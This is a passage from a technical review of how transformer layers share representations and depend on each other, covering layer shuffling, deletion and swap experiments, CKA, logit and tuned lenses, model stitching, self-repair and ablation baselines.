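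When the remaining layers ran in random order, LayerDrop failed at every size, while LayerShuffle's performance declined gradually. Training a network to work without some layers therefore did not teach it to accept the rest in a different order. LayerDrop can skip the layer that usually comes before another, but it never gives a layer the output of one that should come later.

### Layers that can tell their position

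In the variant with position classifiers, the classifiers predicted a layer's position correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that a layer's input contains enough information to determine the layer's position. This may seem to conflict with the layers sharing a representation, since nobody could tell how far processing had gone from a stream that looked the same at every depth.

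But a common representation requires only that layers use the same directions for the same information, even if the information itself changes. For example, if every layer added 1 to the same coordinate of the stream, any layer could read its position from that coordinate, whichever layers had run before it. In random order, the earlier layers could be any of 2,048 combinations of the other 11, so a code that worked only between particular pairs of layers would be of little use. A reliable counter is therefore easier to explain if the layers share at least their code for position.

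The residual stream can also indicate depth even if no layer has learned to record it. The class token starts from the same vector for every image, and each layer's update dilutes that vector. If the starting vector has length 1 and each update adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to everything before it, the cosine between the class token and its starting vector is 0.89 after one layer, 0.63 after six and 0.52 after eleven. A layer could estimate its position from this cosine.

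The 99.99 per cent figure also comes from a network trained to make position easy to predict. Its training loss included the errors of all 12 position classifiers as well as the image classification error. The result shows that layers can learn to track their position under random ordering, but not that layers in the plain LayerShuffle network do so, since nobody trained position classifiers on that network with its weights frozen.

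Freiberger and colleagues also tested layers that had no position classifier. Giving each layer its position raised random-order accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the layers either already had that information or barely needed it. The researchers also recorded one layer's outputs for 1,000 images while varying its position, then plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. Outputs from different positions tended to fall in different regions, and those from the earliest positions formed a separate group.

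They interpret the plot as showing that the layer adapts to its position. However, the layer's output includes its input, so the outputs would differ by position even if the layer added the same update every time. Plotting only the updates would avoid this problem.

If layers do adapt, a network can accept any layer order and still work through a fixed sequence of steps. Take the stream (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 0) and two identical layers, each of which copies a into b if b is empty and otherwise copies b into c. The result is (1, 1, 1) whichever layer runs first, because either layer can carry out either step, but the copy into c always depends on the earlier copy into b. A layer might instead learn to add almost nothing when it receives an input it can't process, a possibility Freiberger and colleagues leave for future work.

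Their merging experiment is better evidence of a shared representation. They trained 12 LayerShuffle networks from the same starting weights and built 100 new networks, each with one layer from every original. These scored an average of 59.68 per cent in random order, only 3 points below the originals, although no two of their layers had trained together. The layers must therefore be able to use one another's outputs without having adapted to each other specifically.

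The same procedure with ordinary networks gave an average of 1.87 per cent, even with the layers in their normal order. That is surprisingly low for networks that shared their starting weights and were trained for only one further pass, so this comparison needs repeating.

### Probing and swapping layers in tabular models

A researcher can test whether a code changes with depth by training a classifier on the stream at one depth and applying it at another. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025) did this in *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* with transformers that make predictions from tables. Such a model receives rows with known answers, such as records of customers who did or didn't close an account, together with new rows. It predicts the answers for the new rows in a single run, without changing its weights.

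Balef and colleagues tested whether all the layers share a representation in three tabular transformers, TabPFN v1, TabPFN v2 and TabICL. They used 15 tasks with two possible answers, on tables of 748 to 10,000 rows. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and averaged it over the tasks. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A classifier trained on the output of one layer generally worked well on later layers but not on earlier ones. This pattern was clearest in TabPFN v2 and weakest in TabICL, and in TabPFN v1 it appeared only in the early layers. Balef and colleagues conclude that later layers keep earlier information and add new features. In the three-number chain from the first section, a classifier trained to read b after layer A would still work after layer B, but one trained to read c after layer B would fail after layer A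 because c has not been computed yet.

The probes are evidence that information stays in the same directions, at least the part that helps predict the answer, but they don't show that later layers use that information.

Swapping two layers did the most damage when it involved early layers. In TabPFN v2, swapping middle layers also did significant damage, and Balef and colleagues suggest that those layers share a representation space but perform different operations. TabPFN v2 had both the clearest sign of lasting features and a strong dependence on order in its middle layers. Balef and colleagues conclude that only subsets of layers share a representation, but the swaps alone can't support that conclusion, as the chain example shows.

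Skipping layers divided the models in a similar way. TabPFN v1 and TabICL relied most on their early layers, and skipping their last ones barely hurt performance, while TabPFN v2 needed several middle layers. Running a layer twice did little harm and helped on some tasks. Balef and colleagues contrast this with the damage from repetition in Llama 2, where the copies replaced other layers. They note that they used one data split and one trained version of each model, and that the effects varied between tasks.

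*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a larger study by the same researchers, covers six tabular models and 49 tasks. It describes tabular models, especially TabPFN v2, as considerably more sensitive to layer swaps than language models. The researchers suggest that layers may have adapted to each other in a hierarchy of features, or that a swap is hard to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once. The second suggestion can't by itself explain the difference, because a swap also disturbs two layers in a language model.

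Normalisation could contribute to TabPFN v2's sensitivity to swaps. The model rescales the residual stream after each addition, so the stream doesn't grow with depth and later updates don't become small relative to it. But TabPFN v1 does the same and was less sensitive to swaps in the middle, so normalisation can't be the full explanation either.

Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, separated the loss of a layer's computation from the mismatch that its removal creates. In eight tabular models, they replaced a run of consecutive layers with a single affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They fitted the map to each dataset without using the answers. Replacing half the layers lowered median AUC on classification tasks by at most 0.002.

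With only one layer and no map, most models' performance fell to chance. With the map, three of the eight stayed within 0.007 of their original median AUC. Much of the damage from deletion in those three models therefore came from giving the remaining parts a vector in the wrong form, and isn't evidence that the missing layers carried out a long series of nonlinear steps. The map does some computation of its own, though, and in a small test model it performed much worse when fitted to other tasks.

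Similarity between layers was again a poor predictor of whether a layer could be replaced. The output of TabICL's last layer was the least similar to the other layers' outputs, yet the affine map could replace that layer completely.

### Effects of training on order tolerance

Vision transformers with the same architecture can differ greatly in how well they tolerate changes to their layers. Viespoli and Nanni compared ViT-Base with DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture but was trained on fewer images, with more random alteration of the images and more regularisation. DeiT-Base tolerated about twice as many deletions before collapsing. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on larger datasets were less tolerant of missing layers, and suggested that these models make fuller use of their capacity.

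A model can also be trained with identical layers. Balef and colleagues (2026) trained a small tabular model with six separate layers and another with one layer that ran six times. The looped model performed almost as well with a fifth of the parameters, while a model that ran a single layer once did clearly worse. The six passes are interchangeable because they use the same weights, but each works on the output of the one before.

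LayerShuffle shows that separate layers can also learn to work in any order. It used the same 12-layer architecture as the network that scored 0.13 per cent, so that network failed because of what its layers had learned, not because of a limit of the transformer design. Residual connections and attention permit order tolerance, but ordinary training does not directly encourage it, since the layers always run in the same order. The Llama 2 results suggest that some tolerance can arise anyway, at least among the middle layers, but the amount has to be measured for each trained model.

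## Other measurements of shared representation and of dependence between layers

Researchers can test whether layers share a representation by comparing the residual stream at different depths. They can test whether a later layer depends on an earlier one by skipping the earlier layer and recording how the later layer's update changes. Both tests are more direct than measuring output error.

### Cosine similarity and CKA

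The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is

cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|).

Sun and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare hidden states in Llama 2, where it may have been high because each layer made only a small update to the hidden state. A constant shared by every vector can also raise the cosine. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but without the constant 10 they point in opposite directions. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) report cosines often close to 1 between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B, and attribute them to the known tendency of transformer vectors to point in similar directions.

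Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes such constants. To compare two layers, researchers run the same inputs through the network and collect the layers' outputs in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting the mean of each column, they compute

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that this is the same as measuring how similar the inputs are to each other at each layer, then comparing the two patterns. If both layers place dogs near other dogs and far from cars, CKA is high, whichever directions they use to do so.

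A rotated copy of a set of vectors shows why this is not enough for a common representation.

| Input | Original output | Output rotated by 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −2) | (2, 0) |

Rotation preserves the distances between the inputs' vectors, so CKA is exactly 1. But each vector is at right angles to its rotated copy, and a layer that reads only the first coordinate would receive 1, −1, 0, 0 from the originals and 0, 0, −2, 2 from the copies. Given the copies, it could no longer distinguish inputs 1 and 2, and it would respond to inputs 3 and 4, which it ignored before.

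Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to ignore rotation because two networks trained from different starting weights can learn the same features in different directions. This is a drawback when comparing layers within a single residual network. Each layer's weights respond to fixed directions in the residual stream, so a rotation that CKA ignores could still prevent a layer from using the information in the stream.

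A low CKA doesn't rule out a common representation either. Suppose one layer's output has a single coordinate that is 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. A later layer keeps this coordinate and adds an unrelated one with values of 3 and −3. CKA between the two outputs is 0.11, although any layer that could read the original coordinate from the first output could also read it from the second.

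### Logit lens and tuned lens

The logit lens, which Lad and colleagues used to track predictions, applies the model's output step to an intermediate hidden state h:

scores = N(h) W.

N is the final normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token. Applying them directly after a layer amounts to deleting all the later layers. If the prediction is sensible, the layer already encodes it in the directions that the output step reads. If it isn't, the layer may encode a sensible prediction in other directions, or the model may not have computed one yet.

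*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives examples of the logit lens failing badly. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction had a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits from the model's own. For comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

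The tuned lens adds an affine map for each layer:

scores = N(A h + b) W.

Belrose and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train the matrix A and the constant vector b to bring the prediction close to the model's final one. The constant can supply the average of the missing updates, and the matrix can correct for a change of coordinates. The tuned lens lowers perplexity and seems to use much the same information as the model, since directions that strongly influenced the lens also tended to influence the model's output.

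The need for a map suggests that layers can hold the same information in coordinates that shift with depth. Belrose and colleagues found more evidence of this shift in the covariance matrices of Pythia 12B's hidden states, which record how much the stream varies in each direction. They used a cosine to compare these matrices across layers. Unlike CKA, this cosine changes under rotation, and it is 0.47 for the rotated vectors in the table. Two directions with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, similarity declines smoothly as layers get further apart.

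Neighbouring layers seem to largely share coordinates, at least for information that helps predict the next token. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with a modest rise in prediction loss. The rise was smaller where the layers' covariance matrices were more alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

The tuned lens's map can also perform some of the later layers' computation. In the three-number chain from the first section, one layer adds a to b and the next adds b to c. Both steps are linear, so a matrix could copy a directly into c before either layer has run. The tuned lens would then read the final answer from a stream in which c is still zero, and its success could look like a shift of coordinates. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens for a related reason in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They wanted to know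 how close each hidden state already is to a readable answer, not what it would become after further processing.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a newer method that replaces the trained map with the average Jacobian from one layer to a later one. This method doesn't need training on predictions, but the average Jacobian still includes the linear part of what the layers in between compute, so the same ambiguity remains.

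### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a map, usually affine. Researchers train only the map. If the stitched network works well, they infer that the two layers at the join have similar representations. The two parts can also come from the same network, which then skips or repeats the layers between them. Belrose and colleagues point out that the tuned lens is a stitch from an intermediate layer to the output step.

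Skipping a layer in a residual network also stitches two layers together, but without a map between them. It therefore tests whether the next layer can use an earlier layer's output unchanged, as a shared representation requires. Stitching with a trained affine map tests the weaker condition that such a map can convert the output into a form the next layer can use.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show how much the map can hide differences between representations. They trained ten small ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every pair of layers. They trained some maps to maximise the stitched network's accuracy and fitted others to reproduce the vectors that the receiving part normally gets. For each layer, they then looked for the most similar layer in the same network, which should always be the layer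 itself, and in another network, where it should be the layer in the same position.

| Measure | Finds the same layer (ResNet / transformer) | Finds the corresponding layer (ResNet / transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained for accuracy | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Stitch fitted to the vectors | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |

With the maps trained for accuracy, a layer often looked more similar to a different layer than to itself. These maps started as maps fitted to the vectors, which passed this test, so training for accuracy caused the failure. Balogh and Jelasity argue that such maps give the receiving layers vectors unlike any they normally get, but that these vectors still lead to the right category. If so, high accuracy shows that the earlier output contains enough information for the task, but not that the layers encode it in similar ways.

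Fitting the map to the usual vectors has the opposite weakness, because poor results may understate how much two layers share. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that maps fitted this way could not reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10, while maps trained for the task reached nearly 90 per cent for many pairs of layers. The map is fitted to reproduce every feature, including ones that don't matter, so it may reproduce the important ones poorly.

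### Effects of a skipped layer on later updates

None of these methods tests whether one layer needs another's result. Csordás and colleagues tested this by running a prompt normally, running it again without layer s, and comparing the update of each later layer l in the two runs:

change = |g_l − g_l′| / |g_l|,

where g_l is the usual update and g_l′ is the update after the skip. If l comes directly after s, the numerator is the length of δ, the part of l's update that exists only because s ran first. For more distant layers, the change can also pass through the layers in between. The researchers recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, and also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

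Most of Csordás and colleagues' experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, with ten mathematical word problems from GSM8K. They repeated the main tests on the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions and on Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama changed many later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less but affected the output about as much. They conclude that the late layers do important work largely independently of each other. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that the later feed-forward parts of two models produced much the same output in either of two neighbouring positions.

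Using the largest change makes the low values more convincing, because even the most affected token didn't depend strongly on the skipped layer. The high values are weaker evidence, since a single unusual token could produce them. Small updates could again explain the low values. Updates in Llama 3.1 70B shrank sharply relative to the stream around the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. Dividing each change by the relative size of the skipped update would show whether later layers are also less sensitive.

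Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only for tokens before a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of Llama had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers near the top. They infer that the late layers refine the current prediction and don't compute results for reuse. The effect must decline somewhat with depth, because a layer's update can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. But that would produce a gradual decline, not a sharp drop near the middle.

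In a variant that isolates direct effects, they removed one layer's contribution from a later layer's input without letting the change spread through the layers in between. Few pairs of layers showed strong effects, but some of those pairs were far apart, so swapping neighbouring layers would miss their links.

In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to work independently of each other's results for previous tokens until about layer 40, where the model began to combine those results, and a single layer gathered most of the earlier information. So not all language models have dependent layers in the first half and independent layers in the second. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* concludes from layer deletions that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text, so the late layers' relative independence doesn't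 make them dispensable.

### Multi-step questions

A model that solves a problem in stages within one pass should use more layers for longer problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later tokens:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l.

They computed the score for math problems of different difficulty levels and for factual questions that require different numbers of steps, using 20 examples per level. The score did not rise with difficulty. They also replaced one token's hidden state with an average at different layers to find the layer after which that token no longer mattered. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and tokens for later steps did not matter into deeper layers than tokens for earlier steps.

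Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures finds the depth at which updates stop partly opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it. This depth was between 56 and 75 per cent of the way through the model in all but one of 36 combinations of model and task, with no consistent increase from easy to hard tasks. A logit-lens measure placed the equivalent point more than 90 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-32B. For one small model, the same measure gave 7 per cent on GSM8K and 89 per cent on harder problems, an instability that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Neither measure directly tests whether layers depend on each other.

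Curth and colleagues suspected that such tests were not controlled enough to detect a difference, because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. They used short family stories in which the model had to combine a chain of 2 to 10 relationships and answer with a single token, such as "grandson". In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. A shift of coordinates can't easily explain this, because the logit lens uses the same output step for short and long chains. But short chains may produce stronger signals that become readable sooner, even if the model doesn't work through the relationships in order.

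In a second test, Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original hidden state at one token and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information about the relationship generally spread to other tokens at earlier layers than in shorter ones. They call the evidence from pretrained models limited. The evidence was clearer after they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, especially when they changed all the weights, but those models lost their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps. Transformers can therefore learn to use depth in this way, even if ordinary language training encourages it only weakly.

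*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) measures the layers at which intermediate and final answers become readable. In three-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.6 on average, while the two intermediate answers became readable at layers 17.8 and 15.3. This is evidence against a simple scheme in which each group of layers completes one step and passes the result to the next group. It doesn't rule out sequential dependence, because an answer that is readable early may be a guess by association, and intermediate results can reach the last token from earlier tokens.

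### Shallow and deep models

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation. They fitted a linear map from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B to each layer of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's hidden states. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

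The two models process the same tokens and make the same kind of prediction, so we would expect their early layers to match and their late layers to match anyway. A layer's best match can also leave a large error, which could contain new computation. The experiment is better evidence that the deeper model doesn't first repeat the shallow model's whole computation and then add steps. If it did, the shallow model's last layers would match layers well before the end of the deeper one. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models.

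### Interactions among several layers

*Functional Depth Is Learned* extends δ to groups of layers. For layers A, B and C, it runs every subset in the original order and computes

U = F(ABC) − F(AB) − F(AC) − F(BC) + F(A) + F(B) + F(C) − x,

where F gives the stream after the listed layers have run on input x. This removes everything that single layers or pairs can explain. If each layer doubles a starting value of 1, for example, U is 8 − 4 − 4 − 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 1. The last layer adds 4 in the full run, so U is a quarter as large as its update.

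The table gives this ratio, averaged over groups of consecutive layers, for the earliest and latest versions of four models that the study measured.

| Model | Two layers, early → late | Six layers, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

In the trained models, the part of a layer's update that depends on its neighbour is at least half as long as the whole update, so these neighbours are clearly not independent. But the ratio of the two lengths is already 0.30 to 0.39 when the models have had little or no training, so a sizeable δ can arise without any useful sequence of steps.

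The researchers tested whether the dependence affects the output by subtracting U from the stream and comparing the damage with that from a random vector of the same length. Subtracting U did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For pairs of layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 6.6, compared with 3.0 for a random vector. For groups of three the factors were 809 and 2.0, but for groups of six they were 1,253 and 898. Most of the damage in the largest groups could therefore come from the vector's length rather than the computation it represents.

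Zou and colleagues also removed δ, but for most middle layers of LLaMA-7B this changed perplexity little. The models differ, and if the perplexity figures above are averages over the whole network, a few sensitive pairs near the first layer could account for much of the increase. Applying both tests to each pair of neighbouring layers in one model would show what explains the difference in results.

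*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses Jacobians to test whether the directions that one layer affects most are the ones the next layer is most sensitive to. The overlap was close to random for most neighbouring layers, but it peaked at 3.8 times the random level in the middle of a trained OLMo model. δ can be large even when the strongest directions overlap little, because the rest of an update can still affect the next layer.

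*Functional Depth Is Learned* also compares dependence with CKA. Pairs of layers with a higher CKA tended to depend on each other less, but the correlation ranged from −0.19 to −0.66 across seven models. In Amber-7B, removing the two, three or four consecutive layers with the highest CKA gave perplexities of 55.7, 32.1 and 49.9, while removing those with the lowest gave 26.9, 25.7 and 34.8. Weak dependence did not reliably identify layers that could be removed with little harm either. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 depended on each other the least of any pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1.

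### Four combinations

Whether layers use the same coordinates is only partly independent of whether they depend on one another. If a feature moves to another direction in the residual stream, some layer must read it in the old direction and write it in the new one, so that layer depends on whichever layer first wrote the feature. Layers that use different coordinates can be independent only if each builds its own version of the information from the starting vector.

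Neighbouring Pythia layers seem closest to the second row below, since they largely share coordinates but affect each other's updates. Layers further apart are closer to the fourth row. The entries describe ideal cases. A shift of coordinates means that the same information moves to different directions.

| Combination | Cosine similarity | CKA | Logit lens at a middle layer | Tuned lens or affine stitch | Later update after a skip |
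|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinates, independent layers | High if updates are small | High if updates are small | Gives a rough answer | Adds little | Hardly changes |
| Shared coordinates, dependent layers | High if updates are small | High if updates are small | Fails until the necessary layers have run | Also fails until then, unless the missing steps are nearly linear | Changes considerably |
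| Shifting coordinates, independent layers | Falls with distance | Can stay high | Fails | Gives a rough answer | Hardly changes |
| Shifting coordinates, dependent layers | Falls with distance | Can stay high | Fails | Works once the necessary layers have run | Changes considerably |

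## How these tests mislead

Deleting or moving a layer can do more or less damage than the layer's role would suggest, and an average score can hide which abilities the network has lost. These problems affect both image and language models, and most can be controlled for.

### Self-repair

Damage can be misleadingly small when later parts of the network make up for the missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of its top answer, which is the answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

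An attention part's direct effect on this logit is what its own output contributes at the final output step. Removing the part shows its total effect, which also includes any changes in later parts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removal also deprives later parts of an input. In one example, removing the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later parts restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

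Some of this came from a backup taking over, and some from a reduction in what McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Late feed-forward parts often lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention part that supported the answer was missing. Suppose an attention part adds 1 to a logit and a later feed-forward part responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the attention part removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other part has replaced it. People usually take mild damage as a sign that later parts depend little on the deleted one, but here the damage is mild because the later part depends on it so closely.

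The model was trained without dropout or layer skipping, so self-repair doesn't require either. This weakens Lad and colleagues' suggestion that dropout makes GPT-2 unusually tolerant, although dropout could still add to the effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. For many heads in later layers of Pythia-1B, self-repair was partial on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the logit rose after the removal.

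Part of the repair needed no response from any later layer. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If the head's direct effect drops to zero, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · direct effect.

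If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. Elsewhere they give 30 per cent as the share of self-repair that rescaling explains, which is a different quantity.

Backup heads are also evidence about shared representation. In GPT-2 Small, some heads copy a name into the answer, and later heads do so if the earlier ones are missing. When Rushing and Nanda gave the later heads the stream that the earlier ones normally read, the later heads began copying names too, so both groups must respond to the same signal in the stream. But heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups.

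### Layers that reverse their predecessors

A form of correction also occurs in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring updates in roughly the first two thirds of the model pointed partly in opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show this pattern.

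Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors from 0 to 2. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed it, the next layer's update pointed partly in the same direction as the removed contribution, especially in early layers. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it doesn't normally reach.

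The first-order algebra from the first section shows how a deletion test can mislead when a later layer reverses part or all of an earlier layer's update. Deleting layer A removes (I + J_B) g_A from the stream, where J_B g_A is layer B's response to A's update. If B reverses half of that update, so that J_B g_A = −½ g_A, deleting A changes the stream by only half the length of the update. Running the two layers in parallel, which prevents B from responding to A, changes the stream by the same amount. If B reverses the whole update, deleting A changes nothing, but running the layers in parallel leaves A's full update uncorrected.

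Complete reversal does seem to occur in some directions. Patrawala and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring layers with opposing updates and examined the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's update was strongest. In each direction, the later layer tended either to cancel the update almost completely or to reinforce it by about half. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly. These 50 directions also cover only a little over 15 per cent of the update's variance.

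We can't use any of these figures to correct a published KL divergence, because the 70 per cent refers to logits after removing attention parts on factual prompts, and the cosines describe only the next layer's response. It is better to measure a deletion's effect twice, once normally and once with every later update and the final normalisation factor held at their original values. The difference between the two results is the net effect of letting them change. Recording the later updates separately, as Csordás and colleagues did, shows which layers respond.

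### Small updates in a growing stream

A layer may also seem dispensable because its update is small compared with the residual stream, as in residual image networks. Most current language models use pre-normalisation, which means that each attention or feed-forward part takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, so the size of its update doesn't automatically grow with the stream. If the stream grows at every layer while the updates stay the same size, later layers come close to returning their input unchanged.

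Sun, Song and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) that this is why deep layers contribute so little. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and found that many layers beyond the 18th had little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, which normalises the stream after each addition, deep layers mattered more than early ones.

They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. With pre-normalisation, removing most layers after the first hardly changed the score on easy science questions. With normalisation after each addition, early layers were dispensable but later ones were critical. A design choice can therefore affect which layers a model can do without, whether or not its layers share a representation. However, models this small may score too close to guessing for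 the sizes of the losses to mean much.

The deep layers may not be close to identity maps. Sun, Song and colleagues report that nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B have an angular distance below 0.2 from the layer before, which they describe as high similarity. By their formula, 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees. To turn the residual stream that far, a layer would have to add a vector at least 59 per cent as long as the stream.

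Pre-normalisation alone doesn't make deep layers weak. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, which uses pre-normalisation, grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, almost fivefold in total. The outputs of the model's attention and feed-forward parts grew at about the same rate, partly because it had learned larger weights in later layers.

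To lengthen the stream by 4.5 per cent, a layer must add a vector at least 4.5 per cent as long as the stream, or about 30 per cent as long if the vector is at right angles to the stream. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that this growth lets a model outweigh old information that it can't easily cancel. In some other models, the stream became shorter at certain depths, so its growth has to be measured for each network.

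A deletion study should therefore give the relative length of every update, |g(x)|/|x|, next to the damage.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the choice of baseline

Tests can also overstate a layer's importance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which removing a component does damage. It uses "deletion" for the loss of information that the component would have supplied, and "spoofing" for the harm done by the value that replaces the component's output. That value may suggest a different input or conflict with the rest of the stream in a way that never happened in training.

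The mix of the two depends on the baseline, the value that replaces the removed update.

| Baseline | Replacement for the update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Removes constants that later layers expect and can change the stream's length considerably |
| Mean | The average update | The average may be unlike any real update |
| Resampled | The update from an unrelated text | Can introduce information about the wrong text |
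| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Has to be found by training and depends on the task |

For example, if a layer writes 1 along some direction half the time and −1 the other half, its average output along that direction is 0, a value that later layers have never received from it.

Optimal ablation replaces a layer's output with the fixed value that gives the lowest average loss, so it can't do more damage than any other replacement that ignores the input. This holds even for random replacements, because their average loss is an average over fixed values, and the best fixed value does at least as well as that. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled ablation is therefore spoofing, meaning that it comes from the replacement value misleading later layers and not from the loss of information.

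Li and Janson compared the baselines in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward part, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. So at least 89 per cent of the damage from zero-ablating that component came from spoofing.

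The percentages may be quite different for whole layers and ordinary text. Optimal ablation can also understate what a component does, because all the test sentences have the same form. The constant that replaces the component's output is fitted to these sentences, so it can give later layers the information that a name must come next, even if the removed component normally provided it.

The effect of normalisation depends on what replaces the deleted output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Zero ablation increased the scaling of the remaining stream on all of those tokens, mean ablation on 99 per cent and resampling on 91 per cent. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. Most of the layer deletions described in earlier sections are zero ablations, so some of the damage they cause is probably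 spoofing.

Swaps have the same problem, even though they use no baseline. A layer moved ahead of another may write a misleading update because its input has an unusual length or lacks a constant that is normally present, even if it doesn't depend on any particular result from the other layer. Heavy damage from a swap is therefore not enough to establish sequential dependence.

### Matched random interventions

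A large change to a network's activations can do harm simply because it is large, so we need to compare a deletion or swap with a random change of the same size. For a swap, we could measure the difference it makes to the residual stream just after the two layers, then run the intact model and add a random vector of that length at the same point. If the swap does less harm than the random vector, later layers tolerate this particular difference well. If it does more, the difference lies in directions that later layers rely on.

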